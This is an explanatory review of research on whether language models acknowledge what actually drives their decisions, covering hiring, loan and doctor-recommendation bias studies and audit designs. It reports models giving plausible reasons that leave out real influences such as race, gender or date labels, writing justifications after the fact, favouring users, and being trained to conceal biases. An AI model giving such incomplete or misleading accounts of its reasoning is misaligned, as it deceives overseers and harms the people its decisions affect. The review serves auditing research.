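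When such a rule is put into words, a reader could also mistake it for a list of words to look for. The variables *amazing* and *worse* were both on for the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", although neither word appears in it. On average, only about 10% of activations came from a text that contained the variable's name. On five of the tasks, rules built from 32 words in the text predicted 74.6% of decisions, compared with 80.4% for a single internal variable.

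To check whether the variables pointed to words that mattered, the researchers deleted the words linked to the most influential variable and, as a control, the same number of random words. The targeted deletions moved the classifier in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than the random ones. This is evidence that the rule is relevant, but deleting a word can change several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one variable.

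### When people state their own criteria

Psychologists have long compared people's stated rules with their decisions. In a *policy-capturing* study, a person judges many cases described by the same few features, such as job applicants with different grades and amounts of experience. Researchers use regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, and also ask the person to state those weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the features. In a 1971 review of this research, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that people overestimated the weight they gave to minor features and underestimated their reliance on a few major ones.

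People's lists of reasons can therefore be longer than the rules that predict their decisions, whereas the loan screener's list was too short. A mismatch can also come from the regression. If grades and test scores rise together, it may give most of the weight to one when the person was looking at the other.

Stated criteria can also change to suit the candidate. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others with more formal education. Participants rated education as more important when the male applicant had it, although they did not see the man and the woman as having different strengths when their credentials were the same. Each participant could give a reasonable explanation based on the applicant's actual credentials, even though the standard had shifted.

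The responses to Tamika Williams and Todd Baker in Karvonen and Marks's experiment have a similar pattern. A regression can detect such shifts only if it lets the weights differ between groups, as Wang and colleagues' second regression does.

Uhlmann and Cohen found that discrimination disappeared when people committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender. An auditor could try the same with a language model by having it write down, before it sees any names, how much each qualification should count. The auditor could then use regression on its later decisions to check whether it kept to those weights for every group.

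## Why a model does not mention an influence

When a model leaves religion out of its reasons for a loan decision, the omission can have several causes. A planted rule can reproduce only some of them, and a finding about silence transfers only if the silence has the same cause in both settings. Four explanations are plausible:

- *Lack of access*: the factor changes the decision, but the parts of the network that put reasons into words cannot use information about it.
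- *Learned reticence*: the model could report the factor, but training has taught it not to give race, gender or religion as a reason.
- *After-the-fact justification*: the decision is settled before the model writes its reasons, and the model then writes reasons that suit it.
- *Small shift*: the factor moves every score slightly, as the congregation did in the toy loan screener, and no single case contains anything that stands out.

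More than one can be true of the same model, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Neutral and sensitive cues with equal effects | Cues with large effects | Answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of access | Both rarely mentioned | Still rarely mentioned | No better than an outsider's guess |
| Learned reticence | Neutral cue mentioned more | Sensitive cue still left out | A denial or disclaimer |
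| After-the-fact justification | Whichever sounds like a good reason | Same | Another plausible account |
| Small shift | Both rarely mentioned | Mentioned more often | Perhaps right about the overall tendency |

An early experiment included both kinds of cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, and their explanations argued for that answer without mentioning the pattern. The researchers also asked questions that invited social stereotypes, and the explanations justified stereotyped answers without naming the stereotype as an influence. Models are not trained to avoid mentioning a pattern of A answers, so a learned reluctance to mention certain influences cannot explain both results. But the two kinds of question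 differed in many ways besides sensitivity, and the models are now several generations old.

### Large effects that go unmentioned

If models left influences out only because they were small, they would mention the large ones. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that had to pick the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing. A label after each text gave a made-up fact about it, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and measured how far the choices followed them. The table shows the results for dates in five of the models.

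| Model | Shift, factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Shift, creative writing | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on creative writing and never mentioned the date. Neither a small shift nor a sensitive attribute explains this, because the date label decided most of the choices and a date is not sensitive.

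Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers and 5% of its reasons for creative writing, although the date affected its choices about equally in both tasks. It was therefore able to mention the date at least sometimes. A recent date is a sensible reason to trust a factual answer but a poor reason to prefer a story, so the difference is consistent with the model picking reasons that sound good. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude only that acknowledgement depends on the domain and the style of the texts.

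Small effects are more open to dispute. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had six small open models and GPT-4o-mini each recommend one of five fictitious family doctors and explain the choice in a sentence or two. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor's rating, fee, other details and place in the list, and used names to signal gender and ethnicity. They then compared the factors that affected the choices with those mentioned in 21,143 stated reasons.

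| Feature | Largest effect on the chance of being chosen | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating | 31.4 points | 57–91%, depending on the model |
| Visit fee | 20.0 points | 42–56% |
| Place in the list | 6.8 points | 4% or less |
| Ethnicity signalled by name | 2.9 points | 0.03% or less |
| Gender signalled by name | 2.5 points | 0.03% or less |

A female name raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points. Each list of five had an average of 2.5 female names, so the models would have made about 6% of their choices differently if those names had been male (2.5 × 2.5 points). A model that mentioned gender every time it was decisive would have mentioned it in about 6% of its reasons, 200 times the highest rate observed.

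This does not refute the small-shift explanation, because a model may have no way of telling which cases the name decided. (Some of the 2.5 points may also belong to particular names rather than to gender, since the models treated different names from the same group differently.)

### Neutral and sensitive cues

Gillani and Baig found that the models almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity, and rarely mentioned list position, although its effect was more than twice as large. Learned reticence could explain the silence about gender and ethnicity, but it is a less natural explanation for list position, which isn't sensitive. Both gender and list position are bad reasons for recommending a doctor.

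A fair comparison needs a neutral cue that has the same effect as the sensitive one and is equally irrelevant to the decision. None of the studies discussed here has such a pair. The availability of video appointments raised a doctor's chances by 2.8 points, close to the effect of a female name, but it is also a legitimate reason to choose someone. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a formal tone raised loan approvals by 3 to 4 points in two models, and that gender and race had similar effects, usually 2 to 6 points, across hiring, loans and university admissions. However, their automated search reported only influences that models cited in fewer than 30% of the relevant responses, so it can't show which kind of cue models more often fail to mention.

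They also found that most factors were either clearly cited or clearly not. Effect sizes vary gradually, so this split suggests that whether a model mentions a factor doesn't depend only on the size of its effect. The kind of factor seems to matter too. In hiring, for example, models openly discussed an applicant's international experience and distance from the job.

Even among neutral cues, acknowledgement varies widely. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested seven kinds of hint in 770 cases. Models acknowledged a hint from an authority 72% of the time and a hint expressed as confidence only 36% of the time, though they were recorded as having seen the hint in 88% to 91% of cases. A 30-point difference between a neutral and a sensitive cue would therefore not by itself show that sensitivity was the cause.

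Whether a model mentions a cue also depends on how the cue is worded and where it appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), all 15 models acknowledged explicit cues about a preference more often than implicit ones, and cues in the user's message more often than cues in text returned by a tool. Names and dialects only imply race, while a rating or fee is stated explicitly. Some of the models' apparent failure to mention race may therefore reflect a general tendency to mention implicit cues less often.

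A model's final answer can leave out an influence that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the private reasoning and final answers of open models for words related to a hint. Where a hint involving unethical information had influenced the answer, 63% of responses contained such words only in the reasoning. The figure was 39% for hints based on a user's authority, such as a professor's opinion, and 72% for hints in a category labelled "consistency". Consistency hints carry no obvious stigma, so discretion about an embarrassing source seems unlikely to fully explain the omissions. Final answers also leave out many things simply because they are shorter than the reasoning.

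The best evidence that training affects what models write about race comes from an experiment by Arnold and colleagues with urns and coloured chips, in which models often refused to use the report of a person described as Black. Identity was the stated justification in 65% of responses when the description used the word "Black", but in only 3% with a different wording, which suggests that the models had learned to be cautious about the word. However, this caution led them to disclaim race rather than leave it unmentioned. After declaring race irrelevant, the smaller OpenAI models disregarded the report 82 to 88% of the time.

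In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, by contrast, Claude 4 Sonnet did not mention race for any of the 63 résumés with changed decisions. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, which could itself have discouraged the model from citing race. Running the same résumés without that instruction would show how much it contributed. Developers' choices may also matter, since xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentions demographic factors much more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested.

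### Asking the model

Direct questions should separate a model that cannot report an influence from one that does not volunteer it, but asking about a factor's general importance tests very little. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 choose between would-be immigrants and interviewed it about its criteria. It answered that country of origin "generally holds less significance" than education, skills or the reason for applying. This was roughly right, since its choices showed no strong preferences between countries, but common sense would have produced the same answer. The choices also showed a slight preference for women.

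Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked what the model would have decided if it had not known the person's race and gender. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' templates, each with eight combinations of race and gender. They knew the true answer because they could also run every scenario with race and gender removed.

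They measured the distance between the two answers in log odds. A distance of 3.85 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

| Instruction | Distance from the blinded answer, Qwen2.5 7B | Distance from the blinded answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

If a model could detect how race and gender had changed its answer, it could reverse the change. Both models did worst when asked to do this. The instructions narrowed some of the gaps between groups but moved the answers further from the blinded ones. One would expect this from a model that corrects for bias in general without access to its own starting point.

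Some of the distance may have other causes. Adding an instruction can change a model's answer regardless of what the instruction says, and the blinded scenarios also replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The test is therefore good evidence that the models could not simulate their own unbiased decisions, but weaker evidence that they had no information about the influence of race.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer given by a copy of itself that had seen only the blinded scenario. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and no significant bias by race or gender remained. In disputes between the user and another person, however, the models still favoured the user. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not, and Qwen2.5 showed a similar gap. The researchers call this favouritism "knowing" because the models had seen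 an unbiased answer and rejected it. The models showed no comparable resistance for race and gender, which makes it less likely that they were protecting a preference they were aware of in those cases.

Sometimes a model may not mention a user's race because it never thought about it. Tonneau and colleagues checked how often models recognised a user as Black. GPT-5.2 did so 99% of the time when the user stated it, but only 9 to 36% of the time from a name and 10% from dialect. OLMo-2, an open model, never inferred it from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model, by 4 to 8% depending on the task. If OLMo-2 reported that it had not considered the user's race, that might be true even though dialect had influenced its answer.

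That explanation cannot fully account for the hiring results, because Karvonen and Marks narrowed the racial gap by editing a direction associated with race. Something related to race was present in the activations and affected the decision, but the model may still have been unable to describe it. Work on planted preferences shows that a model can act on a preference it cannot report accurately. At an early point in training, Atkinson and colleagues' largest model chose accurately but reported its preference weights poorly, and this seemed to depend on where in the network the preferences were stored.

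### Reasons that fit the decision

Some experiments have the model explain its choice only after making it. In Gillani and Baig's study, the models normally named a doctor before giving a reason. Because a language model writes its text in order, the reason could not have led to the choice. In a test where the reason came first, the ranking of the main features stayed the same, but the test used only 189 lists of doctors, too few to show whether effects as small as those of gender had changed.

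In other experiments the model wrote its reasoning before its decision, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the loan example printed by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 treats the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The model may have already decided and then written reasoning to fit. Or the sentence about religion might have made it slightly more charitable as it weighed the debts, in which case the cue changed the reasoning and the reasoning produced the approval.

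Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by inserting the reasoning written for one version of the application into the other version and letting the model decide from there. If the decision followed the inserted reasoning, the reasoning mattered, but if it followed the applicant's religion, the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

One result suggests that models do not always decide before they write their reasons. In the hiring experiment with the Meta text, reasoning first nearly eliminated Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap, so writing the reasons must have changed some of the decisions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model cannot solve a task without it, but these models can screen résumés by answering only yes or no.

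### When a guess would point the wrong way

A model that correctly reports an influence may only have guessed it. Singh and colleagues found this problem in an experiment that seemed to show models predicting labels derived from their own activations. When they relabelled the examples at random, so that models could no longer infer the labels from the meaning of the text, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

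Race in hiring offers a natural version of that check. Human employers have tended to favour white applicants, while several audits find that recent models favour Black ones. When asked which group its decisions favour, a model that bases its answer on patterns of human discrimination will often name the wrong group. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than it would be if models shared the human bias.

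The test is not conclusive, because a newer model may have been trained on text about those audits. It works best with models that have opposite biases, such as the pair Gao and colleagues tested on the same task, where GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates.

| How the model arrives at its answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo would name | Llama-3.1-8B would name |
|---|---|---|
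| From human discrimination | White candidates | White candidates |
| From published audits of language models | Black candidates | Black candidates |
| From a rule that it must be fair | Neither | Neither |
| From access to its own tendency | White candidates | Black candidates |

Only access gives the right answer for both models. With two models, luck could produce the same pattern, so a real test would need many models and tasks. A model could also answer "neither" either because it is reticent or because it doesn't know. Researchers could follow up with a forced choice, asking which group a difference would favour if there were one. A model that knew but had learned to deny it might still choose correctly more often than chance.

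The diagnostic is less useful for other attributes. Employers and models both tend to disfavour disabled applicants, so guessing would usually give the right answer. For gender, the human experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed found a small advantage for women overall, but a model might predict that women are at a disadvantage.

Christian and Mazor's results offer weak evidence of this kind of guessing. When asked to ignore gender, or to answer as if gender were unknown, Qwen2.5 favoured women slightly more than before. A model that already favoured women would shift this way if it corrected for ordinary human sexism, but the change was small and could be chance.

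### What neutral planted rules can test

Planted rules about hotels or word strings are well suited to studying lack of access because these subjects are not sensitive. When a model cannot report a random preference about hotel noise, the sensitivity of the subject does not explain the omission.

Tests with planted rules can also check for after-the-fact justification. An experimenter who knows the rule can swap the reasoning between two cases, as described above, and see whether the decisions follow the text or the rule. To study small shifts, the experimenter could plant one feature at several strengths, from enough to decide most cases down to one point in sixty, and record how often the model mentions it at each strength. To supply the missing comparison for gender, researchers could train a model to give 2.5 extra points to doctors whose surnames contain a certain letter, then count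 how often its reasons mention the letter.

A test that plants a neutral rule cannot reproduce learned reticence, because developers have not taught models to avoid the rule's subject. Experimenters can, however, train or instruct a model to conceal an influence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning, and their search found 85% of these secret biases. But a model told to hide one named preference may differ from one that has learned a general caution about race from millions of examples.

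To study that caution, researchers need to plant a rule about a sensitive attribute, as in the earlier proposal to give religion and savings equal weights in a loan task. They could also train half the copies of a model to favour applicants with Black-sounding names and the other half to favour those with white-sounding names. This would expose guessing, because the same guess about race would be right for only half of the copies.
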